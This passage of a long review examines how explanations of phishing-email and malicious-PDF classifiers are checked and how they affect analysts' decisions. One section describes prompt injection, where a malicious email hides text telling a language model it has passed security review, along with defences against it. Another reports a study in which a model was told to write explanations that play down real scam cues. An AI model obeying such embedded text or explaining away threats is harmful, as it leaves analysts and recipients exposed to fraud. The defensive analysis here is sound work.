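Microsoft's main result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. The calculation assumes that the agent makes no errors and that analysts review only the emails it flags as malicious, which is how the product worked at the time. The factor falls to 3.1 if the agent catches 80% of malicious emails, 80% of the emails it flags are malicious, and a higher share of all mail is malicious. In both cases, Bono attributes 83% of the gain to the shorter queue and 17% to the verdicts and explanations together. The trial didn't test the explanations separately from the verdicts,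 so it can't show whether the explanations helped.

The planted errors revealed over-reliance in one direction:

| Agent's verdict | With the agent | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly benign: analyst missed the threat | 46% | 17% |
| Wrongly malicious: analyst also called it malicious | 54% | 48% |

The first difference is large and statistically significant, while the second could easily be due to chance. Analysts with the agent also spent about 50% longer on malicious emails than the control group, so they were not simply approving its alerts. But many of them seem to have stopped looking when the agent called an email benign, either because its explanation was reassuring or because of the verdict alone. Bono wrote the false explanations to avoid any obvious conflict with the email, whereas a real mistake by the agent might contain a detail that gives it away.

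Bono concludes that analysts gain little from reviewing emails the agent has called benign, because they tend to agree with it. But this review may still be useful, since the analysts caught 54% of the wrong benign verdicts. If the agent catches 80% of malicious emails and analysts confirm 88% of those, the team finds about 70% of the threats. If analysts also reviewed the emails the agent called benign and caught 54% of the threats it missed, the total would rise to about 81%, close to the control group's 79%. The extra review would take most of the time that the agent saves, so the choice depends on how much harm a missed email could do.

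### Making each claim checkable

A tool can make a generated explanation easier to check by requiring the model to return separate fields instead of a paragraph. For the supplier email, the record might be:

```
verdict     malicious

claim 1     asks the recipient to reply for payment details
quote       "Reply to this message for bank details"
location    body, characters 88–125

claim 2     replies go to a different domain from the sender's
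quote       "billing@parcel-notes.example"
location    From
quote       "norbury.accounts@quickpost.example"
location    Reply-To
```

If the verdict has its own field, a program can compare it with the classifier's verdict and reject any mismatch. When a classifier made the decision, it is better for the program to copy that verdict directly and have the language model write only the claims. EXPLICATE scored 96.8% for agreement between explanations and verdicts, which suggests that some of its explanations at least partly contradicted their verdicts.

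The program then searches for each quotation in the artifact. It should ignore differences in spacing, because a strict search would miss "we must hold your next delivery", which runs over a line break in the supplier email. It should reject paraphrases. This check would have rejected "account suspended" in the EXPLICATE sample. PhishXplain has the model return the number of a marked element, which the program can look up. This avoids part of the problem, but the model can still return the wrong number.

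Some claims can't be supported by quoting the email. The program can check "the message has no attachment" by counting the attachments, but a claim like "this domain was registered last week" needs a lookup record that includes a date and a source. If the model makes such a claim without a supporting record, the display should omit it or mark it as unverified.

A matching quotation proves that the words are in the email, but not that they affected the verdict. To test that, the tool can delete the quoted passage and run the model again. One run isn't enough, because language models sometimes change their verdict for trivial reasons. In *Trustworthiness Calibration Framework for Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Ganiuly and Smaiyl (2025) replaced words in test emails with synonyms and altered the punctuation, while keeping the meaning similar. GPT-4 changed its verdict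 on 9% of the emails, and Llama 3 8B on 12%.

A fair test therefore compares several runs on each version of the email. Suppose the model classifies the full supplier email as malicious in 9 of 10 runs. Removing the request to reply for bank details lowers this to 3 of 10, while removing an unrelated passage of similar length leaves it at 9 of 10. The request then probably affects the verdict. If removing it had not changed the verdict, the model might not have used the request, or the remaining evidence might have been enough.

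A quotation can be accurate, and even influence the verdict, while the conclusion drawn from it is wrong:

| True evidence in the supplier email | Wrong inference | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The DMARC check passed | Norbury Fasteners sent the message | The check passed for parcel-notes.example |
| The sender's address is billing@parcel-notes.example | The message is fraudulent | The address is not at Norbury's usual domain |
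| The subject says "Invoice 4471" | This is a routine bill | The sender mentions an invoice number |

The first inference might lead an analyst to close the alert, and the second to block a supplier's genuine billing firm. Searching the email would not catch either error. A tool can reduce the risk by using prewritten wording for common types of evidence, as PhishXplain does. For a DMARC pass, the wording could always be "Authentication passed for [domain]. This does not confirm that the email came from the company named in the display name."

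An and colleagues studied what happens when an explanation cites real cues but plays them down. They took scam messages that a classifier had correctly detected and told GPT-5.2 to write explanations that mentioned the influential words but interpreted them as harmless. One message said a bank account had been suspended and asked for an immediate update. The misleading explanation described this as a routine security procedure.

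The 28 participants rated these explanations 3.00 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.27 for explanations that kept the warning. The rating for referring to specific cues fell much less, from 3.89 to 3.66, a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few people, the study could have missed a real drop. It also collected only ratings, so we don't know whether anyone would have trusted the scam. But the results suggest that a check on whether an explanation cites evidence would pass many explanations with a wrong interpretation of that evidence.

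The gap between scores for citing cues and scores for helpfulness was even wider when language models judged the explanations. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the misleading explanations an average of 4.50 for citing cues and 1.50 for helpfulness. A developer who uses a model to grade explanations should therefore ask separately whether each conclusion follows from the text quoted to support it.

### Emails that address the model

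The sender of a malicious email may expect a language model to process it, and can include text addressed to the model, such as a claim that the message has already passed a security review. The sender can use HTML to hide this text from the recipient. A language model receives its instructions and the email as one stream of text, so it can mistake part of the email for an instruction. This is called prompt injection. An and colleagues list it as one possible cause of explanations that play down a threat, but they did not test it.

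If a separate classifier produces the verdict, hidden text addressed to the language model could soften the explanation, but the verdict would stay malicious. If one model does both jobs, the same text could also change the verdict, and the explanation would then support the wrong answer. Sajad's Flan-T5 layer is harder to attack this way because it receives only ten words from the email, while EXPLICATE passes the whole message to its language model.

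Developers can mark where the email begins and ends and tell the model to treat everything in between as material to examine. This helps, but the model may not always follow the instruction, so the tool should require a separate check before anything in the email can close an alert. The tool should also show the analyst any passage that seems to address the model. Norbury Fasteners would have no reason to hide a note to a security filter in an invoice, so such a note would be stronger evidence against the supplier email than the deadline in it.

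## Checking that the highlighted evidence is what the model used

A tool may display the script in the blank-page PDF as the reason for a malicious verdict even though the classifier relied on something else. An explanation has high fidelity if it matches what the classifier used. Plausibility is how convincing an expert finds the explanation. Both are separate from whether the verdict is correct, which depends on whether the file is malicious.

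Suppose the single page in that PDF is US letter size, and the classifier has somehow learned to suspect letter-size pages. These combinations are then possible:

| The classifier relied on | The explanation lists | Fidelity | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| the script | the script | high | high |
| the page size | the page size | high | low |
| the page size | the script | low | high |

The verdict in each row could be right or wrong. An expert would approve of an explanation that lists the script, without learning that the classifier had based its verdict on the file's paper size. Finding that out requires testing the classifier itself.

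### Removing the evidence and scoring again

The most direct test is to neutralise a feature and run the classifier again. Neutralising means giving the feature the value it would have in a file without the suspicious property. For missing fonts, the tester sets the row to "fonts present".

The blank-page PDF scores 0.95. Neutralising the script (J) lowers this to 0.30, neutralising the automatic action (A) lowers it to 0.70, and neutralising the missing fonts (F) lowers it to 0.80, so at a threshold of 0.50 only J reverses the verdict. A and F also raised the score, but the classifier would still have flagged the file if either one alone were removed.

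A tester can check a whole ranking by neutralising the features one after another, starting with the highest-ranked:

```
J, then A, then F    0.95 → 0.30 → 0.20 → 0.10    average 0.39
F, then A, then J    0.95 → 0.80 → 0.50 → 0.10    average 0.59
```

A lower average means the ranking put the influential features first. An explanation that ranked missing fonts above the script would do worse on this test, even if it looked sensible.

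The test can mislead when two features carry the same information. Suppose a classifier flags any file whose /JavaScript or /JS count is above zero. When both are above zero, setting one to zero doesn't change the verdict, even though the verdict depends entirely on these two counts. Testers should also neutralise related features together, such as all those that trace back to object 5.

### Deleting part of a real file

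Analysts look at objects, not rows of numbers, so a tester may prefer to delete object 5 from the PDF and extract the features again. This one deletion has several effects:

- The /JavaScript and /JS counts fall from 1 to 0.
- The path /OpenAction/JS disappears.
- The number of objects and the file size fall.
- The positions of later keywords shift.

If the score drops, the drop reflects the combined effect of all these changes, so it can't confirm the attribution of any one feature. The deletion also damages the file, because the catalog's opening action now points to an object that doesn't exist. The training data may contain no file like that, so the new score could result from the damage.

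Replacing content usually disrupts a file less than deleting it. In the supplier email, a tester can keep the Reply-To line but change its address to match the From address. In the PDF, they can replace the script in object 6 with a harmless one of about the same length. A classifier that only counts keywords would still score the file at about 0.95, which would show the analyst that it reacts to the presence of a script, not to what the script does. A similar edit to an unrelated object serves as a control, because it shows how much the score changes just because the file was edited.

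### Which attribution methods pass

In 2019, Warnecke and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four neural networks, including a PDF classifier with 135 features. They used six criteria:

- Descriptive accuracy is the removal test: the score should fall quickly as the top features go.
- Sparsity is high if a few features receive most of the attribution.
- Completeness requires a usable explanation for every possible input.
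- Stability requires the same top features each time the method runs on a file.
- Efficiency concerns whether explanations arrive without holding up the expert.
- Robustness means that an attacker can't manipulate the explanation separately from the verdict.

For the PDF classifier, they measured the following:

| Method | Removal test (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Shared top-ten features between runs | Time per file |
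|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.206 | 0.858 | 100% | under 0.1 ms |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.213 | 0.856 | 100% | under 0.1 ms |
| Plain gradients | 0.213 | 0.856 | 100% | under 0.1 ms |
| LIME | 0.257 | 0.752 | 45% | 28 ms |
| LEMNA | 0.405 | 0.727 | 30% | 2,600 ms |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.565 | 0.716 | 41% | 430 ms |

Warnecke and colleagues rated integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation best across all four networks. They recommend LIME when the tool has no access to the network's internals. But two LIME runs on the same PDF shared fewer than half of their top ten features on average, so an analyst who reopened an alert could find different reasons for the same verdict.

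Completeness was a particular problem for benign verdicts. LIME, LEMNA and Kernel SHAP need some of their altered copies of a file to change class. Setting features to zero often turns a malicious file benign, but it rarely turns a benign file malicious. For an Android malware classifier, only 31% of the benign apps had at least 5% of their altered copies classified as malicious. An analyst checking whether the classifier had missed a threat could therefore receive an empty explanation.

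No method did well on robustness. Earlier research had shown that an attacker could change either the explanation or the verdict without changing the other. Those attacks mostly rely on tiny changes to images, but a PDF's features change in whole steps and the altered file still has to work. Warnecke and colleagues therefore could not say how serious the threat is for security classifiers.

The ranking covers only neural networks, so it doesn't apply to TreeSHAP on the tree ensembles that many PDF detectors use. The removal test sets features to zero, which may favour methods that treat zero as "removed". Like those methods, the test can't measure the effect of a missing element, so a good score doesn't show that a method can.

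Warnecke and colleagues also tested a method for companies that can query a classifier but can't inspect its internals. The company trains its own network to imitate the classifier's verdicts, then explains that network. For the PDF classifier, these explanations shared about 55% of their top ten features with explanations of the original. This may be better than LIME, but nearly half the evidence shown to the analyst would still differ from the evidence in explanations of the original.

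### One expert and eight rankings

Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a review that appeared at a conference in 2023, combined such measurements with interviews. For their PDF case study, they trained a three-layer neural network on the same kind of 135-feature data. It classified 99.6% of the test files correctly. They then applied eight attribution methods to its malicious verdicts, and the methods disagreed about which features came first:

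| Method | Three highest-ranked features |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | average, latest and earliest image position |
| DeepLIFT, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation | the same three |
| LIME | /JS count, smallest object length, capital letters in the keywords field |
| SHAP | latest image position, earliest end-of-file marker, earliest image position |
| Occlusion, which replaces one feature at a time | time zone of the creation date, creation time, number of startxref markers |

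In Bhusal and colleagues' table, only LIME and plain gradients have a JavaScript count in the top ten, although they write that most of the methods captured key signs of malware such as the JavaScript counts. Warnecke and colleagues found that JavaScript counts dominated the integrated gradients explanations of their PDF network. Both results could be faithful, because they describe different networks.

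The expert who reviewed the rankings had more than ten years of experience in security. They said at once that they would use only integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, the methods that put image positions first. They were curious about one of SHAP's features, the number of dots in the author field, because they had never thought of it as a sign of malware. They also asked for real examples and an explanation in words. These are useful comments about plausibility, but the expert had no way to check which features the network used, and another expert might have preferred a different list.

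Occlusion shows how the two standards can conflict. Averaged over three security tasks, it scored 0.676 for faithfulness, a measure of whether the features with the largest attributions also cause the largest changes in the model's output. Integrated gradients scored 0.777, LIME 0.217 and SHAP 0.171. Bhusal and colleagues still gave Occlusion their lowest rating because its explanations looked poor, and they concluded that numerical measures can mislead. But the network may really have relied on the time zone of the creation date, in which case Occlusion correctly revealed a flaw in the network. The published averages don't separate the PDF task from the others, so they can't show whether this happened.

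Another test detects explanations that barely depend on the classifier. The tester replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and explains the same file again. The random weights contain no information about malware, so the attributions should change a great deal. Bhusal and colleagues cite research in which some explanation methods gave nearly the same attributions as before.

### Setting explanations beside experts' reasons

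*SAGE Intrusion Detection System* (Smith, Acquesta and colleagues, 2021), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, compared explanations of a classifier's verdicts with the reasons five security experts gave for theirs. The classifier was a random forest of 500 trees, trained on PDFRate data with 135 features. The experts had between two and ten years of experience. Each received the metadata of 20 PDFs, from which the features are derived, but not the files themselves. For each PDF, they gave a verdict, their confidence in it, and separate lists of signs that the file was malicious or benign.

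All five experts called one of the files malicious. A less experienced expert listed its time zone, JavaScript, a form and a web address. A more experienced one added that it had a single page, little content, hardly any metadata, inconsistent date formats and a link to a local file that hinted at hacking tools. More experienced experts gave longer lists, but they were not clearly more accurate or confident.

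The report prints the comparison for four of the 20 files. It sets the experts' reasons beside explanations from TreeSHAP and from SHAP-Dep, a version of SHAP that takes account of correlations between features. The table gives leading reasons for the verdict the experts favoured, with the number of experts in brackets:

| File | Experts | TreeSHAP | SHAP-Dep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, malicious | JavaScript (5), encryption (1) | /JavaScript count, /JS count | page count, action count |
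| 2, malicious | JavaScript (5), time zone (5) | /JavaScript count, /JS count | page count, unusual page boxes |
| 3, malicious | JavaScript (5), automatic action (4) | font count, last end-of-file marker | time zone, /JS count |
| 4, probably benign | number of objects (3), JavaScript (2) | /JavaScript count, font count | stream and end-of-file markers |

TreeSHAP's results matched the experts' judgments more often, though frequently only about JavaScript. For the third file, its score for the /JavaScript count pointed slightly towards benign, while all five experts considered JavaScript a sign of malice.

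Across all 20 files, the experts' reasons matched 20% of the features in the SHAP explanations and 8% of those in the SHAP-Dep explanations. The two methods' explanations overlapped by less than 20%. One domain expert judged all the matches. The SHAP version is TreeSHAP in the report's main text but Kernel SHAP in the appendix with these percentages, so it isn't certain which one produced them.

Part of the mismatch comes from the limits of the features. The experts gave 82 different reasons. The developer of PDFRate judged that 33 of them were each fully captured by a single feature and another nine by several features together. The remaining 40, such as "normal looking metadata", were too abstract for the features to represent well. But the experts repeated the simple reasons more often, so the features could have expressed about 70% of all the reasons listed, counting repeats, which would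 have allowed far more than 20% agreement.

The low overlap measures plausibility, although Smith and colleagues present it as a sign of low fidelity on real data. The experts explained their own judgements without knowing how the forest reached its verdicts. If SHAP ranks fonts above JavaScript, the ranking may misrepresent what the forest used, or the forest may have relied on fonts. Smith and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities in the appendix. A removal test on the same 20 files would have helped to distinguish them.

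### Correlated features and joint effects

To measure fidelity directly, Smith and colleagues used small formulas for which they could calculate the right answer. Two of them were:

```
separate effects   y = 2a + 3b + c + d
joint effect       y = 2a + 3b + c × d

fidelity of one feature = 1 − | correct share − estimated share |
```

The inputs a, b, c and d vary randomly around zero, with standard deviations of 1, 2, 3 and 4. An input's correct share is its Shapley value, where the payoff for a set of inputs is the variance in y that the set explains. The team generated 1,000 examples from each formula, trained a random forest on them and explained the forest with several methods. They repeated the test with a and b perfectly correlated.

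All the methods came closest to the correct shares when the effects were separate and the inputs independent. Correlation between inputs reduced the fidelity of the explanations, and the joint effect of c and d reduced it more. The methods assigned too little importance to c and d and too much to a and b. LIME did noticeably worse than SHAP. Measures built into the forest did best, but they describe the model as a whole and can't explain the verdict on a single file.

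The size of the effect is uncertain, because the test compared two different quantities. The correct shares come from variances, while SHAP explains single predictions. Smith and colleagues say that they combined SHAP's results over the training set, but not how. The usual way is to average the sizes of the attributions, ignoring their signs. Even perfectly exact SHAP values would then differ from the yardstick when the inputs are independent:

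| Input | Separate effects: yardstick | Separate effects: exact SHAP | Joint effect: yardstick | Joint effect: exact SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6% | 13% | 2% | 11% |
| b | 55% | 40% | 20% | 34% |
| c | 14% | 20% | 39% | 27% |
| d | 25% | 27% | 39% | 27% |

Even these exact values give c and d too little credit in the joint formula, and the gaps are larger there than in the separate one. The results could therefore show the same pattern even if SHAP explained every prediction correctly. Smith and colleagues strongly caution against using SHAP, SHAP-Dep and LIME for any model with correlated features or joint effects, which would include nearly every PDF classifier. Their experiment is too indirect to support such a broad warning. The concern is better founded for LIME, because its linear model can't represent joint effects.

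Correlated features cause a more practical problem when a team retrains its classifier. The /JavaScript and /JS counts nearly always rise and fall together, so one version of the model may rely on /JavaScript and the next on /JS. The top line of the explanation then changes, even though both explanations are faithful and lead to object 5. Grouping features by the object they come from hides this harmless difference from the analyst.

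SHAP-Dep is meant to account for correlation by copying missing values only from similar files, but it needs much more data as the number of features grows. According to Smith and colleagues, its inventors tested it with at most ten features. With PDFRate's 135 features, it often listed irrelevant ones. However, it sometimes listed a whole family of features derived from the one metadata field the experts had singled out, so accounting for correlation may still be useful.

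In *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection*, Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024) found similar instability in explanations of network traffic classifiers. They took the features that mattered most to one classifier and tested how well another could detect attacks using only those. They report that the important features usually differed between explanation methods, and that correlated features and training settings changed them further. They conclude that lists of important features have little practical value in security, and recommend decision trees where these are accurate enough.

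That conclusion is stronger than their test supports, because explanations of two classifiers can differ even when both are faithful. But the instability is a good reason not to treat the top feature as a fact about the attack.

### Accidents of the training collection

A faithful explanation is most useful to a model's developers when it highlights features that seem unrelated to malware. Explanations of the PDF network of Warnecke and colleagues listed JavaScript counts, which made sense as signs of malice, but also the number of trailers and the number of US letter-size page boxes, which have no obvious connection with malware. Trailers appeared in 97.7% of the malicious files and 89.3% of the benign ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. Warnecke and colleagues concluded that the network had picked up artifacts of the dataset.

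Such accidents can arise when the benign and malicious files come from different places. If most of the benign files came from American websites and most of the malicious ones from elsewhere, page size would help to separate them. A test set drawn from the same collection has the same accidental difference, so the classifier's accuracy stays high. Bhusal and colleagues also found letter-size page boxes among the listed features, and their network was 99.6% accurate, but they used the same kind of data, so this isn't independent confirmation.

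An attribution method that only matched experts' expectations would list JavaScript and omit page size. The model's accidental reliance on page size would then remain until the company began to receive other kinds of PDF.

Once developers suspect an accidental cue, they can change the page size of some harmless files and see whether the scores change. They can also retrain without the feature and compare accuracy on the old collection and on files from a new source. If accuracy drops only on the old collection, the feature was probably an accidental cue. If it drops on the new source too, the feature may carry real information that nobody had thought of, like the dots in the author field.

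JavaScript was a sensible cue because it was far more common in the malicious files, and the network relied on it heavily. Warnecke and colleagues consider this reliance unsatisfying because an attacker could avoid JavaScript or disguise it.

### Signs that the verdict itself is doubtful

A classifier returns a score for any file, including one unlike anything it was trained on. The explanation can then be faithful while the verdict is little better than a guess. Smith and colleagues tried three measures that compare a file with the training data:

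- Training proximity is the strength with which a file belongs to a dense group of training files, from 0 for an outlier to 1.
- Extrapolation is the distance between the file and the region that the training files span.
- Class ambiguity is based on the distance to the nearest point where the verdict would change.

They applied the measures to a random forest trained on Contagio, a public collection of PDFs. They then compared ordinary files from a university's web and email traffic with malicious files designed to evade detection:

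| Files | Average training proximity | Average distance outside the training region | Average distance to a change of verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contagio (the training files) | 0.742 | 0 | 0.019 |
| University traffic | 0.091 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Evasive malicious PDFs | 0 | 0.084 | 0.017 |

The forest missed about half of the evasive files, but training proximity marked all the evasive files as outliers, and all of them lay outside the training region. A warning that a file is unlike the training data could therefore have helped an analyst when the verdict was wrong.

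The low score for the university traffic is harder to interpret. The average was 0.091, so fewer than one file in five can have scored above 0.5, and a simple cut-off at 0.5 would put a warning on most ordinary traffic. Those warnings would be partly justified, because the forest did only slightly better on these files than on the evasive ones. But Smith and colleagues do not report whether the files with the lowest scores were the ones the forest got wrong, so an analyst can't use the score to choose which verdicts to doubt.

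The comparison is also biased toward the Contagio files, because the forest and the groups were built from them. New files from the same source might score much lower. In one artificial test with eight features and 2,000 training points, the measure labeled 99 of 100 new points in each class as outliers, although they came from the same distributions as the training points. PDFRate has 135 features, and distances become less informative as features are added.

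A classifier's own confidence is easier to obtain but may be a weaker signal. In a preliminary comparison, Smith and colleagues used a neural network's confidence to separate the evasive PDFs from Contagio files. The network was less confident about a randomly chosen evasive file than about a randomly chosen Contagio file about 79% of the time. DeepMCDD, a network designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs, rated the evasive file as less familiar about 96% of the time.

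A company could make a proximity score more useful by calibrating it on its own recent mail. For example, it might mark a PDF as unfamiliar only if the PDF scores below 99% of the files that analysts have already checked. At 100,000 PDFs a day, that would still mark about 1,000. Restricting the warning to files the classifier flagged would keep the number small, but would miss evasive PDFs that the classifier labels benign.

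## Experiments on whether evidence improves people's decisions

Showing an analyst exactly what the classifier used may not help them decide. To test whether it does, researchers run controlled experiments in which they give people different amounts of evidence about cases whose right answer the researchers know, then compare the decisions. Most participants in the experiments below were members of the public, not security analysts, and only one experiment used PDFs.

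The experiments measure accuracy (the share of decisions that are correct), speed (the time each decision takes) and confidence (how sure people say they are). An explanation can improve one and worsen another. An analyst who accepts every verdict without checking it is fast and may feel sure, but is only as accurate as the classifier.

Accuracy can also hide over-reliance, which means accepting a verdict that is wrong:

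| | Analyst accepts the verdict | Analyst rejects the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict is right | Correct decision | Under-reliance |
| Verdict is wrong | Over-reliance | Error caught |

If the supplier email is a fraud and the classifier calls it benign, an analyst who agrees has over-relied on the classifier. Accuracy combines all four cells of the table:

```
accuracy   =  q × a  +  (1 − q) × (1 − w)
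agreement  =  q × a  +  (1 − q) × w
```

Here q is the share of verdicts that are right, a is the share of right verdicts the person accepts, and w is the share of wrong verdicts the person accepts. If q is 95% and a stays the same, raising w from 20% to 80% lowers the person's accuracy by only three percentage points.

### Adding features to a verdict

Stites, Nyre-Yu and colleagues at Sandia tested feature lists in *Sage Advice?* (2021). Their 200 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and probably knew little about security or machine learning. Each person judged 80 emails, half of them spam. They couldn't read the messages, but they saw the sender's name, the subject line, whether the email had a link, an attachment or a photo, and the model's verdict. For four in five emails, they also saw a graph or table of three or seven features, each with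 an importance score.

The supplier email might have looked like this in the three-feature table (the scores are invented):

```
Sender      Norbury Fasteners
Subject     Invoice 4471, payment needed today
Link  no        Attachment  no        Photo  no

Model prediction: Spam

Feature                              Value    Importance
Email sender and address match       no       0.21
Email urgency is implied             yes      0.16
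Email recipient name is mentioned    no       0.05
```

Participants can't see the address that fails to match, so this isn't located evidence. In the baseline condition, participants saw everything except the feature table, including the verdict, so the experiment measured only what the features added to the verdict.

The researchers trained a random forest on 102 emails and calculated importance scores with SHAP. They then picked 80 emails that the forest had classified correctly and created wrong verdicts by reversing the label, leaving the features and scores unchanged. One group of participants received 40 correct verdicts out of 80 (the 50% model), and the other received 70 (the 88% model).

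Smith and colleagues give the average accuracy and the average time per correct answer:

| Display | Accuracy, 50% model | Time, 50% model | Accuracy, 88% model | Time, 88% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 0.57 | 3.80 s | 0.73 | 3.82 s |
| 3 features, graph | 0.57 | 4.03 s | 0.74 | 4.21 s |
| 3 features, table | 0.57 | 4.07 s | 0.74 | 4.02 s |
| 7 features, graph | 0.57 | 3.99 s | 0.72 | 4.16 s |
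| 7 features, table | 0.58 | 4.19 s | 0.74 | 4.22 s |

The features made no measurable difference to accuracy. People took about 0.4 seconds longer with the seven-feature table than with the verdict alone, and they were no faster with graphs than with tables. These decisions took about four seconds, so the times are a poor guide to triage, where an analyst may spend minutes on an alert.

A better model helped much more than any display. Even so, people with the 88% model were right only about 73% of the time, although they could have reached 88% by accepting every verdict. People agreed with the 50% model on about 74% of emails and with the 88% model on about 75%. Putting these averages into the two formulas gives rough estimates of what they accepted:

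| Model | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% accurate | 81% | 67% |
| 88% accurate | 78% | 58% |

People in both groups accepted more than half of the wrong verdicts. Those with the better model were significantly better at recognising false alarms. Smith and colleagues suggest that they may have learned over time what spam looks like from a mostly accurate model.

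The features did contain useful information. The sender's name matched the address in every legitimate email but in only 20% of the spam. Someone who saw that feature for every email and called each mismatch spam would have been right 90% of the time, more often than the better model. But participants may not always have seen the feature, and nobody told them whether their answers were correct, so they had little chance to learn how useful it was.

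### The spam that the model missed

The most worrying result is that when the 88% model labelled spam "Not Spam", people noticed the error most often if they saw the verdict alone, and significantly less often with most of the explanation formats. This drop barely affected overall accuracy because only one of the 16 emails each participant judged per format was spam the model had missed. A fall of 20 percentage points in noticing it would lower accuracy by little more than one point.

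Stites and colleagues conclude that more information from an accurate model can make people comply with its mistakes. Smith and colleagues review earlier experiments that fit this conclusion. In those experiments, people relied more on a model when they received more information about its decisions, even if the information was random or incorrect.

The evidence for this effect is weaker than the evidence for the overall accuracy result. Each person with the 88% model saw only one missed-spam email per format. The researchers also made eight sets of comparisons between formats, one for each kind of verdict under each model, and highlighted this one because it stood out. The size of the effect should not be treated as settled until another team repeats the experiment with more missed spam.

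The artificial errors make the result harder to interpret. When a real classifier misses spam, its attributions usually support the benign verdict. In this experiment the label was "Not Spam", but the features and scores still came from a correct spam verdict. Participants who read them closely might have noticed the conflict, yet people did worse when they saw them. Perhaps they took the presence of an explanation as support for the label without checking that the two matched. Real errors could be even harder to catch, because the explanation would match the wrong label.

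### Evidence for people who have no verdict

In *A novel visual interface enables human detection of malware*, Gutzwiller, Fugate and colleagues (2024) tested whether novices could detect malicious PDFs from evidence alone. They built a display that exposes the contents of a file. Participants who engaged with the display detected malware well above chance and better than a control group.

According to *Article Review 1*, a student's summary of the experiment (Stewart, 2024), the display turned each PDF's raw data into visual patterns. The participants were government employees at a US defence laboratory. The researchers explained how the display worked but not what to look for, and participants answered "Normal", "Anomalous" or "Not Sure".

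Unlike a feature list or located evidence, this display shows the whole file and leaves the viewer to find the suspicious part. With the blank-page PDF, a viewer might notice that the file contains a block of dense data even though its page is empty, but would not learn that the block is a script or that it runs when the document opens.

Stewart reports accuracies of 78.8% for the experimental group and 66.4% for the control group, and says that the control group saw only files without malware. If so, the two percentages measure different skills. A control participant who called every file normal would have scored 100%, but would have missed all the malware in a mixed set. The result also depends on people who "engaged with the tool", who may have been more careful than those who didn't. The experiment suggests that novices can find hidden structure in a PDF when it is shown to them, but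 it doesn't measure how much such a display would add to a classifier's verdict.

*A Defensive Mirroring Framework for Explainable Detection of AI-Enabled Spear Phishing*, by Stavrakas, Crichigno and Hikmet, describes a system that uses evidence from outside the email. It extracts domains, links and other technical details, then searches public sources for information such as a domain's registration date or abuse reports about it. A language model also identifies persuasion tactics, such as false urgency, and quotes examples. Another step combines these findings into a verdict, a likely aim of the attack and a short explanation.

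The 207 participants came through a directory of nonprofit organisations in South Carolina and were not security analysts. They judged real emails from a large university, with personal details removed. One group had no help, another saw the results of the lookups, and a third saw the system's verdict with the written summary:

| Group | People | Phishing emails recognised | Legitimate emails called phishing | Overall accuracy |
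|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 70 | 50.3% | 49.7% | about 51% |
| Lookup results | 70 | 73.7% | 20.3% | about 77% |
| Verdict and summary | 67 | 99.1% | 2.9% | about 98% |

Stavrakas and colleagues checked that people had not simply become more suspicious. They used d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), a measure of how well someone tells two kinds of item apart:

```
d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
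```

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who becomes more inclined to call any email phishing raises both rates, but d′ stays about the same. The rates in the table give a d′ of almost 0 without help, about 1.5 with the lookups and about 4.3 with the verdict and summary. The paper gives a lower value, 2.475, for the last group, possibly because it averages scores calculated separately for each person. With either value, people in both assisted groups distinguished the emails much better than people without help.

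The jump to 98% is the least informative part of this experiment because people in the third group could have reached that score by copying the verdict, if the system was right that often. Stavrakas and colleagues don't report the system's accuracy on these emails, and they acknowledge that they tested its parts together. A group that saw the verdict without the summary would have shown whether the explanation helped.

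The middle group is a better test of evidence, because it had no verdict to copy. Its members gained 26 percentage points in accuracy from facts that the email doesn't contain. For the supplier email, a domain lookup might show that someone registered parcel-notes.example nine days ago, which an analyst couldn't learn by reading the message. But the group without help did no better than chance, so it had a lot of room to improve. Analysts who routinely look up domains themselves would probably gain less accuracy, although they might save time.

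### Warnings that give their reasons

Every warning carries a verdict, so comparing warnings with and without reasons comes closer to isolating the effect of the explanation. In an earlier experiment by Greco and colleagues, cited in *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?* (Cau, Desolda and colleagues, 2025), people followed 20.8% of phishing links after a generic warning and 11.8% after one that described a suspicious feature, which suggests that the explanation changed what people did.

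Cau and colleagues then tested who or what should write the reasons. Their 750 participants were ordinary internet users, most of them recruited through Prolific, an online service for research volunteers. The researchers told them the study was about the design of a new email program so that they wouldn't be looking for fraud. The inbox held 14 emails, two of them phishing. Anyone who clicked a phishing link saw a warning with a short reason and could turn back or continue. A warning also appeared for one genuine email, to imitate a false alarm.

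Each group of 150 people saw a different set of warnings. One group saw feature-based warnings written by experts. The others saw either feature-based or counterfactual warnings written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.3 70B. A feature-based warning might say that a link's text doesn't match its real destination, while a counterfactual one might say that the email would have been safe if the two had matched. Both styles can mention a specific address, but they describe the evidence in words and don't mark it in the message.

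People continued to phishing sites 7.5% of the time with Claude's feature-based warnings and 14.6% of the time with Llama's, though another passage in the paper gives 8.9% and 14.3%. Neither the difference between the two models nor the difference between Claude's warnings and the experts' was statistically significant.

The second of these results doesn't prove that Claude protects people as well as experts do, although Cau and colleagues treat it as proof. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment may have been too small to detect a real one. To show that two warnings are equally good, researchers have to set the largest difference they would tolerate and then show that the true difference is probably smaller. The experts' group also came from the earlier experiment, so the comparison between it and the other groups wasn't randomized.

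The comparison of styles shows why the outcome needs care:

| Style (both language models) | Continued to a phishing site | Continued to the genuine site |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | 11.03% | 14.06% |
| Counterfactual | 12.04% | 10.00% |

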